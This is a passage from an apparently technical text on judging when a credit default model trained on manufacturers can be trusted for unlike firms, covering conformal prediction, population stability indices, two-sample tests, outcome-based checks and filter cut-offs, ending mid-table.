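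### Gaussian-process variance

A Gaussian process is a model that treats the outcomes of similar cases as correlated, with a correlation that fades as the cases get further apart. A formula called the kernel sets how fast it fades. A common choice is

correlation = e^(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where d is the distance between two cases and ℓ is a length that the analyst usually estimates from the training data. Close to the training cases the model's variance is small, and far from them it rises back to the level it had before the model saw any data.

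The cooperative's nearest manufacturer is 1.52 standard deviations away, while a typical manufacturer has a neighbour about 0.25 away. With ℓ = 1, and counting only the nearest neighbour, the variance is 90% of its maximum at the cooperative and 6% at the typical manufacturer. With ℓ = 3, the cooperative's figure falls to 23%. For a given kernel and noise level, the variance depends on where the training cases lie and not on their outcomes, so it is another distance score and does not reflect legal form. Using a length ℓ based on manufacturers for shops is also a guess.

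Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, compared 12 ways of putting a 95% interval around a prediction on seven tabular engineering datasets, such as concrete strength and power-plant output. Under a hard shift, such as concrete older than any in the training data or a type of engine fault missing from it, the 11 methods that always gave an interval captured the true value only 40% to 75% of the time on average. They found no consistent difference between the methods' ranks.

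The methods failed for different reasons. Intervals from trees stopped changing beyond the training range. Ensembles ranked the larger errors correctly but made their intervals too narrow. Gaussian processes sometimes produced intervals that contained every value but were twice as wide as the whole range of outcomes. The choice of kernel, made on the training population, changed their success rate under hard shift by up to 47 percentage points in either direction.

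Results from satellite images are slightly more favorable to Gaussian processes. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), putting one on top of an image model roughly halved the model's overconfidence under heavy cloud. The usual quick fix, which rescales the probabilities to fit clean data, left the calibration error at 0.40 because the clean data contained no information about clouds.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

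Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, turns any model's prediction into a set of outcomes that contains the true one at a guaranteed rate. Suppose the lender also has a model, again fitted to manufacturers, that forecasts next year's profit as a percentage of assets.

1. The lender sets aside 99 manufacturers with known outcomes as calibration cases and does not use them to fit the model.
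2. For each of them it calculates a nonconformity score, which is high when the outcome fits the prediction badly. Here the score is the gap between actual and forecast profit, in percentage points.
3. It sorts the scores and picks the quantile. For n calibration cases and a success rate of 90%, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives this as the score with rank (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. With 99 cases that is the 90th smallest score, say 6 points.
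4. The prediction set for a new firm contains every outcome with a score of 6 or less. If the forecast is 3%, the set runs from −3% to 9%.

If the new firm comes from the same population as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This guarantee doesn't depend on how good the model is, but a bad model gets a high quantile and therefore wide sets.

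The method assumes exchangeability, which means that the 100 firms were equally likely to arrive in any order. A retail cooperative breaks this assumption, because nobody would expect the one shop to appear at random among the factories. The calculation still gives the cooperative a set of plus or minus 6 points, the same as for a manufacturer, so the user sees no warning.

Even when the population has not changed, the guarantee holds only on average over firms. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) points out that a method guaranteeing a 90% success rate for every possible combination of inputs, whatever the distribution of the data, would have to give prediction sets of infinite expected length. Lawal and colleagues found that under a mild shift, the worst subgroup's success rate was 5 to 10 percentage points below the average.

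When the outcome is default, a lender can meet the coverage guarantee without identifying a single failure. Each prediction set can contain "survives", "defaults" or both. If 3% of firms fail, always answering "survives" is right 97% of the time, which meets a 90% target. Calibrating separately on firms that defaulted fixes this, but the quantile rule then requires at least nine of them. With eight, the required rank is nine, so no such score exists and every set must include "defaults". The invented lender has only 30 failures for fitting and calibration together.

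### Weighting the calibration cases

Tibshirani and colleagues restored the guarantee for covariate shift. In their version, each calibration score counts in proportion to its firm's density ratio w, so firms that resemble the new population count for more:

share of firm i = wᵢ / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₉₉ + w_new)

The new firm's own share goes to a score of infinity, since its error is unknown and might be anything.

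Suppose 90 of the 99 calibration firms have a weight of 0.5, and nine small firms with high sales have a weight of 5. If the new firm also has a weight of 5, the total is 95 and each of the nine has a share of 5.3%. If one of the nine has the largest error, 14 points, the scores below 14 hold only 89.5% of the total weight. This is just under the required 90%, so the quantile becomes 14 and the set widens from plus or minus 6 points to plus or minus 14. If the new firm's weight is above 10, its infinite score has a share of more than 10%, and the set contains every possible profit. Researchers call this abstaining, and it is far more useful for a foreign firm than plus or minus 6 points.

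The correction can also make the sets narrower if easy cases are more common in the new population. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the same construction for prior shift, with weights based on how common each outcome is.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested their method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, aiming for prediction intervals that contain the true value 90% of the time. Ordinary conformal prediction achieved 90.2% on test cases from the same population and 82.2% on a test set that they had deliberately skewed. Weighting by the true density ratio raised the latter to 90.8%, and weighting by a ratio estimated with a classifier trained to tell the calibration cases from the new ones gave 91.0%. They made the skewed test set by resampling the original data, so no new case lay outside the data's range and the link between inputs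 and outcome could not change, whereas a lender moving from factories to shops has neither guarantee.

When the two populations overlap less, correcting with a poor estimate of the ratio can be worse than not correcting at all. In *KMM-CP*, Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) tested on the 15% of molecules furthest from the centre of each of five sets. They measured the average gap between the actual and intended success rates, for targets from 50% to 90%.

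| Method | Gap, toxicity data (Tox21) | Gap, HIV data |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 0.409 | 0.185 |
| Weights from a logistic classifier | 0.073 | 0.297 |
| Weights from matching averages, with a cap | 0.053 | 0.087 |
| The same, answering only for the half that overlaps best | 0.015 | 0.013 |

The same classifier removed most of the gap on one dataset but widened it on the other, likely because a few calibration cases received very large weights and the quantile then depended on a handful of scores. In the lender's example above, the 99 firms count as only about 33 equally weighted ones. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes a case where the ratio is about 21 for one group and close to 1 elsewhere, and any bound that scales with the largest ratio treats the calibration set as about 21 times smaller. The last row of the table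 looks best partly because the method gave no answer for the other half of the molecules. That is a strength in a filter, provided the user knows about the missing answers.

On the engineering datasets, the conformal methods achieved at least 94.6% coverage when the test cases came from the training population. Under hard shift, the weighted version stayed near its 95% target on the points it answered, but it declined to answer 85% of all points, and 98% on the five datasets that required extrapolation. Lawal and colleagues found that it abstained just as often with the exact density ratio, so better estimates of the ratio would not have helped. On the concrete data, the weighted version was right for only 67% of the few points it answered. Weighting also can't detect concept shift.

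### An explicit check on the uncertainty estimates

If a model's uncertainty estimates fail on cases from outside the training population, a distance score might show when to distrust them. *Explicit Applicability Domain Calculations Can Help Determine When Uncertainty Estimates Are Less Reliable* (Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson, 2026) tests this on molecules. It calculates each training molecule's average distance to its three nearest training molecules and fits a normal distribution to those averages. A new molecule is outside the domain if its own average distance to its three nearest training molecules falls in the top 5% of that distribution.

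For numerical properties they combined it with conformal prediction at a target of 68%. For yes-or-no properties they used Venn-ABERS predictors, which are closer to what a lender needs because they give probabilities. A Venn-ABERS predictor calibrates the model's raw score twice, once as if the new case were a "no" and once as if it were a "yes", to get a lower probability p₀ and an upper one p₁. It then merges them:

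p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁)

For a firm with p₀ = 2% and p₁ = 5%, this gives 4.9%. The gap between p₀ and p₁ shows how much one more calibration case could change the estimate, but both are calculated from calibration cases in the old population.

Hosni and colleagues tested the check on later molecules or on clusters unlike the training data. On the 21 public datasets with numerical properties, the conformal success rate was lower outside the domain than inside it 75% of the time. Inside the domain, no dataset reached 68% on average, though several came very close. The clearest result came from about 22,000 measurements of how readily a compound dissolves in fat rather than water, made at the agrochemical company Syngenta. Inside the domain, the average success rate exceeded 68% in two of four successive test periods and came very close in a third, while outside the domain it never reached 68%.

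The evidence for Venn-ABERS probabilities is weaker. They were better inside the domain on 25% to 92% of 12 public drug-activity datasets, depending on the measure and the test period. After correction for the number of tests, no measure showed a significant difference on more than half of the datasets. On 12 toxicity datasets, the quality of the probabilities did not differ significantly, probably because only 4 to 20 molecules per test set fell outside the domain. In the drug-activity data, the check put 57% to 96% of the later molecules outside the domain, compared with 5% to 11% of a random test sample. A lender that got a similar result and used its model only inside the domain would be using it for a minority of new applicants.

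Hosni and colleagues make a good case for checking how far a firm is from the training data before using the uncertainty estimate, because an interval calibrated on manufacturers is unreliable for a firm unlike any manufacturer. They suggest that a user could treat every prediction outside the model's domain as having maximum uncertainty. For a default model, that means a probability of default anywhere from 0% to 100%, which a lender can't use to price a loan.

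## Checking a whole portfolio before and after outcomes are known

A distance score or an uncertainty estimate applies to one firm at a time. Once a lender has a few hundred new firms, it can also compare the whole group with the training firms, which can reveal changes too small to notice in any single firm. It can do this immediately, but it can't tell whether the PDs were right until the firms have had time to default.

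### The population stability index

Banks most often make the first comparison with the population stability index (PSI). Suppose the lender sorts its 1,000 training manufacturers by total assets into the smallest quarter (below about 2.7 million euros), the middle half and the largest quarter (above about 10.6 million). It then sorts the 400 firms in its current portfolio by the same limits. The index is

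PSI = Σ (new share − training share) × ln(new share / training share)

| Size group | Training share | Portfolio share | Difference | Log of the ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25% | 45% | +0.20 | +0.588 | 0.118 |
| Medium | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Large | 25% | 15% | −0.10 | −0.511 | 0.051 |
| Total | | | | | 0.191 |

The difference and the log always have the same sign, so gains and losses cannot cancel out.

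du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, attribute the usual reading of the index to Lewis, who proposed that a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and 0.25 or more a substantial one. By that rule, the lender's 0.19 is a small change. But the rule ignores how many firms and groups went into the index. If the population had not changed, the index would roughly follow a chi-square distribution divided by the number of new firms. With three groups and 400 firms it would exceed 0.015 only 5% of the time, so 0.19 is overwhelming evidence that the mix of sizes has changed. With ten groups and 100 firms, an unchanged population would exceed 0.1 about a third of the time.

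Du Pisanie and colleagues propose an average effect size to measure how large a change is regardless of sample size. They divide each group's change in share by √(q(1 − q)), where q is its training share, and average the results using the training shares as weights. The lender's figure is 0.27. They recommend treating anything above 0.1 as practically significant, so this shift is important by their rule, though small by the other one. Their 0.1 threshold is also a convention, based on a few simulated examples. They also suggest measuring the share of firms that the two distributions have in common, which is easier to explain to a manager. Here it is 25% + 40% + 15% = 80%.

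The index also fails when a group is empty in one of the samples. All 1,000 training firms are GmbHs, so a single cooperative in the portfolio makes the index for legal form infinite. Analysts usually replace the zero with a small number, but the result then depends on the number they choose. If 10 of the 400 portfolio firms are cooperatives, a training share of 0.1% gives an index of 0.08 and a share of 0.0001% gives 0.25. By Lewis's rule, only the second is a substantial change.

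### Tests that compare two samples

A two-sample test measures how often two samples from the same population would differ at least as much as the observed ones do. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative shares. In the example, small firms make up 25% of the training firms and 45% of the portfolio, and small and medium firms together make up 75% and 85%, so the largest gap is 0.20. With 1,000 training firms and 400 new ones, chance produces a gap above 0.08 only 5% of the time, so the lender would conclude that the population had changed. With 40 new firms the limit is 0.22, and the lender would not draw that conclusion from the same gap.

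Very large samples cause the opposite problem. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a bank compares 100,000 customers, 50% of them men, with a later 100,000, 50.5% of them men. The test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%, although the effect size is only 0.01 and hardly anyone would rebuild a model over half a percentage point. No two real populations are exactly alike, so a test for exact equality will eventually fail if the sample is large enough. du Pisanie and colleagues report that a typical South African bank can easily score more than 10,000 customers a month for a new product.

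An alarm therefore shows that something has changed, but the change may be harmless. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that engineers use changes in the inputs as a stand-in for lost accuracy because outcomes arrive late, even though the two are only weakly correlated.

Testing each input separately also misses changes in how the inputs combine. Small manufacturers in the training data tend to have high sales for their assets. If small firms in the new portfolio tended to have low sales instead, size and sales could each have the same distribution as before. A classifier can detect this. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes the procedure, which for the lender would be:

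1. Take 400 training firms and the 400 portfolio firms, and label them 0 and 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into two halves.
3. Train a classifier on one half to predict the label from the accounts.
4. Measure its accuracy on the other half.

If both samples come from the same population, the classifier's accuracy should be close to 50%. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) gives the variance of the accuracy in that case as 1/(4n), where n is the number of held-out firms. With 400 held-out firms, the standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 54% is significant at the 5% level. With 40 firms, the accuracy would have to reach 63%, and with 100,000, 50.3% would be enough. The test is weak in small samples because it uses half of the data to train the classifier.

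None of these tests is good at finding a few firms from outside the training population in a large portfolio. Suppose 10 of the 400 firms are cooperatives and the rest are ordinary manufacturers. A classifier that recognised every cooperative but could only guess on the other firms would be 51.25% accurate, which is far from statistically significant.

### What input checks cannot detect

Suppose the lender trained a model on 10,000 factories and now uses it on 10,000 shops. Half of the firms in each group are small and half are large, and the two groups are identical on every other input. Large factories default more often than small ones, but large shops default less often than small ones.

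| | Small firms | Large firms | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted PD, factories and shops | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| Factories that default | 50 of 5,000 | 150 of 5,000 | 200 of 10,000 |
| Shops that default | 150 of 5,000 | 50 of 5,000 | 200 of 10,000 |

The stability index is zero for every input and for the PDs. A classifier trained to tell factories from shops cannot do better than 50%, and the distance scores for single firms are the same in both groups. The model would also pass Nguyen and colleagues' disagreement test, which uses no outcomes from the new firms. Yet its AUC is 0.63 on factories and 0.37 on shops, which is worse than guessing. If the lender turned away every shop with a PD above 2%, it would keep the half that defaults three times as often as the half it rejected. Such a reversal is plausible, since Förstemann's weight on size had opposite signs for micro and large firms.

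If the lender added sector to the inputs, a classifier would separate the two groups perfectly. But it would do so even if shops and factories had the same risks, so the lender still would not know whether the model was wrong.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved a general version of this result in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. They consider an algorithm that receives training cases with outcomes and new cases without them, and they construct two versions of the new population with the same inputs but opposite outcomes. The algorithm receives the same data in both versions and therefore makes the same predictions, so its error rates on the two versions add up to 100%. It is wrong at least half the time on at least one of them, however many cases it has.

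This can happen even under covariate shift. In one of their examples, the training cases lie at the odd positions on a line and all have outcome 0, while the new cases lie at the even positions and all have outcome 1. Covariate shift holds, but only because no position occurs in both populations. Company accounts are similar, because two firms almost never have exactly the same figures.

The theorems leave two conditions that together are enough for a model trained on one population to work on another: the inputs are similarly distributed, and a single rule predicts well in both populations. The lender can test the first condition with the new firms' accounts, but testing the second requires their outcomes. Ben-David and colleagues also show that reweighting the training cases to resemble the new ones can either reduce or increase the error on the new population. In one of their examples,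 the error falls from 100% to almost zero. In another, with the same inputs but the new outcomes reversed, it rises from zero to almost 100%.

These are worst cases, in which the outcome can flip between neighbouring points, whereas default risk presumably changes gradually with a firm's accounts. Without that assumption, a guarantee needs a very large sample, even in an otherwise very favourable setting. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports a lower bound for such a setting from Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*. If three accounting ratios can each take 1,000 values, there are a billion possible sets of accounts, and by this bound a lender needs at least about 24,500 firms in total, old and new, to guarantee an error of at most 10% with 90% probability. A lender that assumes risk changes smoothly can manage with far fewer, but smoothness in the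 ratios doesn't help with a change of legal form.

### Which kind of shift is common in tabular data

How much this blind spot matters depends on how often the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes in practice. Researchers have measured this on tabular data about people, traffic and loans, and their results appear to conflict.

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues found that concept shift was usually the main cause of large accuracy losses. They built a testbed called WhyShift from US census records and traffic data, trained models in one place or year, and tested them in another. To split the loss of accuracy into its causes, they reweighted both populations towards the inputs they had in common. On those shared inputs, a difference in error has to come from a change in how outcomes relate to inputs, which is concept shift. Among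 169 pairs of populations with an accuracy loss of more than 8 percentage points, concept shift was the main cause in 80% according to the paper's introduction and in 87% according to its main analysis.

Individual cases vary a lot. An income model trained on Californians lost 10.3 points in Puerto Rico, and 89% of that loss came from concept shift. A model of public health insurance trained on 2010 data lost 6.4 points in 2017, but only 13% of that loss came from concept shift. A lender that moves from factories to shops is probably closer to the Puerto Rico case, because the two kinds of firm differ in ways that the model's inputs leave out. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) likewise argues that concept shift is common in tabular data because variables are missing, whereas photographs usually contain what a person needs to label them.

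The 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended the testbed to eight datasets and 172 pairs. Concept shift was still the most common kind, and methods designed to be robust to shifts did no better than ordinary ones.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) covers 15 prediction tasks, each with a real shift, such as a move to another region or type of hospital patient. Across these tasks, the loss of accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with the change in the overall outcome rate, and no clear relation to the paper's measure of concept shift.

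The two results are compatible. Gardner and colleagues count any change in the outcome rate, whatever its cause, and concept shift usually changes that rate. Accuracy also depends directly on the rate. The same model, predicting survival for every firm, is 97% accurate when 3% fail and 90% accurate when 10% fail. The two groups also chose different data, and regional comparisons make up most of WhyShift.

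One of the TableShift tasks is to predict whether a household will repay a loan secured on its home. The training and test borrowers have different levels of risk according to an outside estimate. The best tree-based baseline lost 22.6 points of accuracy. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) reports AUC instead, for newer models on this task and two others. Across nine pretrained models, the AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060. The two studies used different models, but a change in the default rate would produce this combination of a large loss of accuracy and a modest loss of AUC.

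Loza and colleagues conclude that the type of shift mattered more than how the models were pretrained, but they had only one dataset for each type, so they could not separate the effect of the shift from that of the dataset. Their firmer result is that models that did better on familiar cases also tended to do better on unfamiliar ones, as in TableShift. Liu and colleagues found that this relationship became weak where concept shift was strong, so a lender cannot assume that its best model for factories will also be its best for shops.

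### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Despite these limits, a lender may want to estimate how well the model works on its new firms before any have defaulted. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that this is possible for an arbitrary model only if the data and the assumptions about the shift together fully determine the new outcome probabilities. No method can therefore work for every kind of shift.

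Suppose that 20% of the training firms have thin equity and default at a rate of 9%, while the other 80% default at a rate of 1%. The overall rate is 2.6%. In the new portfolio, 22% of firms have thin equity. Under covariate shift, each group keeps its default rate, so the new overall rate is 0.22 × 9% + 0.78 × 1%, or about 2.8%. Under prior shift, the share of firms with thin equity stays at 69% among those that default and 19% among those that don't, so the portfolio reaches 22% only if about 6.5% of its firms default. Both estimates follow from the same accounts, and both are plausible.

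The main methods each depend on an assumption of this kind:

| Method | What it uses as the estimate | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Error on old firms, weighted to resemble the new ones | Covariate shift, and similar firms among the old ones |
| Prior-shift estimation | The default rate that best explains the new mix of accounts | Failing firms look alike in both populations, and so do survivors |
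| Average confidence | The error rate implied by the model's own PDs | The PDs are calibrated on the new firms |
| Thresholded confidence | Share of new firms below a confidence limit set on old firms | The same limit still matches the error rate |
| Regression on the shift | Accuracy predicted from the size of the shift, learned from other groups | The new group follows the same pattern |
| Reference model | Agreement with a second model | The second model is right where the first is wrong |
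| Optimal transport | Outcomes of old firms, each paired with a new firm | Only the recording of the inputs changed |

Research on prior shift is active but often isn't about credit. In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang (2026) updates an estimate of the new outcome rate after each case and reports better results than the standard method on two sets of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10.

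Thresholded confidence is Garg and colleagues' own method. Suppose the model never gives a PD above 50%, so it always predicts survival and its error rate equals the default rate, which was 3% among held-out manufacturers. The lender finds the PD that only the riskiest 3% of those manufacturers exceeded, say 12%. If 5% of the new firms have a PD above 12%, the estimated error rate is 5%. On image and text data, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But in the constructed example, the estimate would be the same for the shops as for the factories, and it would not reveal that the ranking was reversed.

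Some methods draw on information from outside the model. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) uses many datasets with known outcomes to learn how accuracy falls as the measured shift grows. A lender with eleven sectors would have eleven points for learning that relation. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) observes that a model's outputs become a less reliable guide to its accuracy once the population shifts, so it compares them with a blend of the model's predictions and those of a large general-purpose model. The lender's nearest equivalent to the general-purpose model's prediction would be a rating from an agency that has seen many shops, if it can get one.

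Leest and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption is wrong. They predicted which customers of a music service would cancel, and estimated the model's F1 score on new data without outcomes. In one scenario, customers had actually become less active. In another, a database fault set the activity records of half the customers to zero. Importance weighting was off by 0.01 in the first scenario and 0.16 in the second, while optimal transport was off by 0.41 and 0.05. When both happened at once, importance weighting was off by 0.11 and optimal transport by 0.36, while assuming that nothing had changed was off by only 0.06.

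A lender could face the same choice if its data supplier began recording missing sales as zero. Before estimating anything, it should check whether the firms or the records have changed, for example by comparing some of the figures with the original accounts. After that, the range between the covariate-shift and prior-shift estimates reflects the uncertainty better than either estimate alone, though a concept shift can push the true rate outside it.

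### Testing default rates and ranking by group

Once outcomes arrive, the lender can test the model directly. Suppose it has lent to 400 cooperatives, each with a predicted PD of 2%. It expects eight defaults and observes 14. If 2% were right and the firms defaulted independently, the chance of 14 or more would be

P(X ≥ 14) = 1 − Σₖ₌₀¹³ C(400, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98⁴⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 3.3%

If the predicted default rate of 2% were correct, the chance of 13 or more defaults would be 6.2%, so a test at the 5% level raises an alarm only at 14 or more. If the true rate were 4%, the lender would expect 16 defaults but would see 13 or fewer 27% of the time, and the test would then miss the error.

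| Cooperatives | Expected defaults at 2% | Defaults needed for an alarm | Chance of missing a true rate of 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 6 | 79% |
| 400 | 8 | 14 | 27% |

A check that raises no alarm is weak evidence that the model works for a small group. A confidence interval for the default rate shows the lender this more clearly than a pass or fail result does.

Firms also don't default independently, because a recession affects many of them at once. Suppose the long-run default rate is 2%, but it is 1.2% in good years and 2.8% in bad ones, which are equally common. The chance of 14 or more defaults in a given year is then about 12%, compared with about 3% if the rate were 2% every year. If manufacturers also default at nearly twice their predicted rate in the same year, the economy is a more likely cause than the cooperatives' legal form.

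Testing more groups creates more false alarms. Eleven sectors, four size classes and three legal forms make 18 tests, and if they were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 60%. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by 18. The lender would then need 18 defaults among the 400 cooperatives to act, and would miss a true default rate of 4% about two-thirds of the time. It makes more sense to decide in advance which few groups are likely to differ and test those at the full 5%.

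However, the test can miss errors if the groups are too broad. In the constructed example, the shops have 200 defaults against 200 expected, so a test of all shops together passes. Splitting them by size reveals the error, because small shops have 150 defaults against 50 expected.

General tests search for such groups automatically. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) keeps each case's inputs and draws an artificial outcome from the model's predicted probability. It then trains a classifier to distinguish real outcomes from artificial ones. If the probabilities are right, the classifier should do no better than chance. For the shops, it could learn that a small shop's default is more likely to be real than artificial. But most shops survive in both versions, so its best possible accuracy is only 51%. With half of the 10,000 shops held out, that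 would barely be significant. The direct comparison by size is highly significant, so an analyst who already suspects that size matters should use it instead.

Other methods compare outcomes in the two populations for firms with similar accounts. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) does this with a classifier and the density ratio, and so tests for concept shift itself. Liu and colleagues also find which inputs the shift affects. They fit one model to each population, weighted towards the inputs that the populations share, then fit a shallow decision tree to the differences between the models' predictions. For incomes in California and Puerto Rico, the tree identified college graduates in business and educational jobs. For a lender, it might identify small firms with thin equity. Both methods need outcomes from both populations and enough firms with similar accounts.

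Ranking is harder to test than the level of the PDs. With 14 defaults and 386 survivors, an AUC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.08, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.90. On cooperatives, the AUC of Förstemann's pooled model was about 0.033 lower than that of a model built only for cooperatives. To measure AUC to within 0.033 either way, the lender would need roughly 300 defaults, or about 15,000 cooperatives observed for a year at a default rate of 2%. It could detect the reversed ranking in the constructed example with far fewer defaults, but not a moderate loss of accuracy.

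### Late outcomes and rejected applicants

A one-year PD takes a year to check. If the lender starts lending to cooperatives in January and reaches 400 by December, it won't have a full year of outcomes for all of them until the end of the following year. By then, at the same pace, it will have used the same model to lend to another 400.

At the end of the first year, the cooperatives have been borrowers for six months on average. If defaults are spread evenly over time, the lender should expect about four by then. Eight defaults would be twice the expected number, but an analyst who compared them with a full year's PD would see no problem. The lender can adjust the expected number for each firm's time as a borrower, or wait and count only firms that have completed the year. It can also watch for payments that are 30 days late, which appear sooner and are more common than defaults. But a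 cooperative whose members lend it cash in difficult months may pay late less often than a GmbH with the same default risk, so the lender needs to check late payments against defaults once those are known.

The lender never learns whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid. If the model understates the risk of cooperatives, the lender approves too many and eventually sees the extra defaults. But if the model overstates their risk, the lender turns away sound firms, and its data don't show the mistake.

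Rejections can also make a correct model look wrong. Suppose 500 cooperatives apply, all with a PD of 4%, and 20 of them would default. A credit officer who has met the managers rejects 100, including eight of the 20 that would default. The 400 approved firms have 12 defaults, or 3%, and the model appears too cautious. If the lender lowered all its PDs to 3% and stopped using the officer, 4% of the firms would default.

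Analysts often fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that rejected firms would have defaulted as often as approved firms with the same accounts. That assumption fails here because the officer rejected firms for reasons that did not appear in the accounts. Outcomes from a credit bureau are better, but they are available only for rejected firms that borrowed elsewhere, which are probably the safer ones.

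The lender could also approve a random sample of the firms it would normally reject. If it lent 100,000 euros to each of 50 such firms, five (10%) defaulted, and it lost 45% of each defaulted loan, it would lose 225,000 euros before counting interest earned on the other loans. The 95% interval for the default rate would run from about 3% to 22%. The lender could then conclude that a predicted rate of 40% was far too high, but it could not tell whether the true rate was 5% or 15%.

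## Setting the cut-off and testing the filter

To use a dissimilarity score as a filter, the lender must pick a cut-off, the score above which it does not use the model. Analysts can base the cut-off on how far apart the training firms are, how large the model's errors become, or how much wrong decisions cost.

### A percentile of the training distances

The percentile rule sets the cut-off without outcome data. The analyst measures how far each of the 1,000 training firms is from its nearest neighbours, sorts the distances from smallest to largest, and uses the 950th as the cut-off. About 5% of in-scope firms will then fail the filter, even if the model works well on them. The rule assumes that future in-scope firms resemble the training firms, and that the model starts to go wrong roughly where training firms become rare. The analyst cannot test the second assumption this way, because the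 calculation does not use the model's errors.

The variant in *waywiser* sets the cut-off at the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range, so the share of firms it rejects depends on how the scores are distributed. If they were normally distributed, it would reject about 0.35% of training firms instead of 5%. Distances usually have a longer upper tail, so the real share is probably higher, but a lender that switches rules may still see its rejection rate change severalfold.

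The way the analyst measures the training distances matters as much as the percentile. If the database holds three years of accounts for each firm, the nearest neighbour of most accounts is the same firm a year earlier, so the distances are tiny and nearly every new firm exceeds the limit. Meyer and Pebesma avoid this by measuring each case only against cases in other cross-validation folds, and the result depends on how the folds are chosen. They drew 500 sample points clustered around 50 places. With random folds, the estimated error was 0.021, and the true error inside the resulting area of applicability was 0.024. When they held out whole clusters, the estimated error was 0.039, the area was considerably larger and the true error inside it was 0.043. Both estimates were close to the true error in their own areas, but reporting the larger area with the smaller error would be misleading.

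They also caution that the 95th percentile came from simulations that all shared a similar design. There is some evidence against it from image recognition, where a common version of the rule accepts 95% of the model's correct predictions. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, compared this version with a cut-off that maximises the geometric mean of the share of the model's errors rejected and the share of its correct predictions accepted. The second cut-off rejected more correct predictions but caught more errors, and it scored better on both measures that weigh the two against each other.

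### The distance at which errors become too large

If the lender has outcomes for held-out cases, it can look for the distance at which the model stops being good enough. Schultz and colleagues set the error limit at the error of guessing the average, but a user can choose a stricter one. When they tightened the limit for single predictions to a quarter of that error on artificial data, the best cut-off on their density score fell from 1.00 to 0.74. The share of accepted predictions that were good rose from 93% to 97%, while the share of good predictions that the filter accepted fell from 86% to 73%. Distance can separate useful predictions from useless ones, but it cannot pick out nearly perfect ones. When they tightened the limit to a hundredth of the error of guessing the average, hardly any prediction met it, and only 19% of the accepted ones were good.

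The rule assumes that error rises with distance, and that the model's error on a new case will be about the same as on a held-out case at the same distance. It also needs held-out cases that are far away. Schultz and colleagues get them by leaving out whole clusters of similar cases, and they show that the method breaks down on data without distinct clusters, because every held-out case is then close to the training data. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* describes how to get a wider range of distances by repeating the cross-validation with several kinds of fold and fitting a curve of error against dissimilarity. This usually moves the cut-off outwards, because the analyst has tested the model on more distant cases.

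*Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) applies the rule to models of 33 properties of materials. Each prediction comes with a label that marks it as inside or outside the model's domain. The rule is harder to use for default models because the error in a PD can be measured only across many firms. A lender with 30 failures will have to use a percentile instead.

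### The risk-coverage curve

Each rule produces a single cut-off, and it helps to see what others would have done. The tool for this comes from research on classifiers that may decline to answer. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) trace that research to papers by Chow and Hellman in 1970. In Chow's version, a classifier should decline when its expected loss from answering exceeds a fixed penalty for declining. This happens in ambiguous cases, such as a firm whose accounts are equally common among failures and survivors. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish this from novelty rejection, which is what a lender needs for a cooperative.

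The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk, the average error among the cases the filter accepts, against coverage, the share of cases it accepts. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) credits the curve to a 2010 paper by El-Yaniv and Wiener. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes how to compute it from a finite sample by sorting the cases by score, accepting them one at a time, and recording coverage and selective risk at each step.

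The table does this for ten firms and the lender's model of next year's profit, whose errors are in percentage points of assets.

| Firm | Distance | Error | Coverage | Average error so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 2 | 10% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 3 | 20% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 1 | 30% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 4 | 40% | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 2 | 50% | 2.4 |
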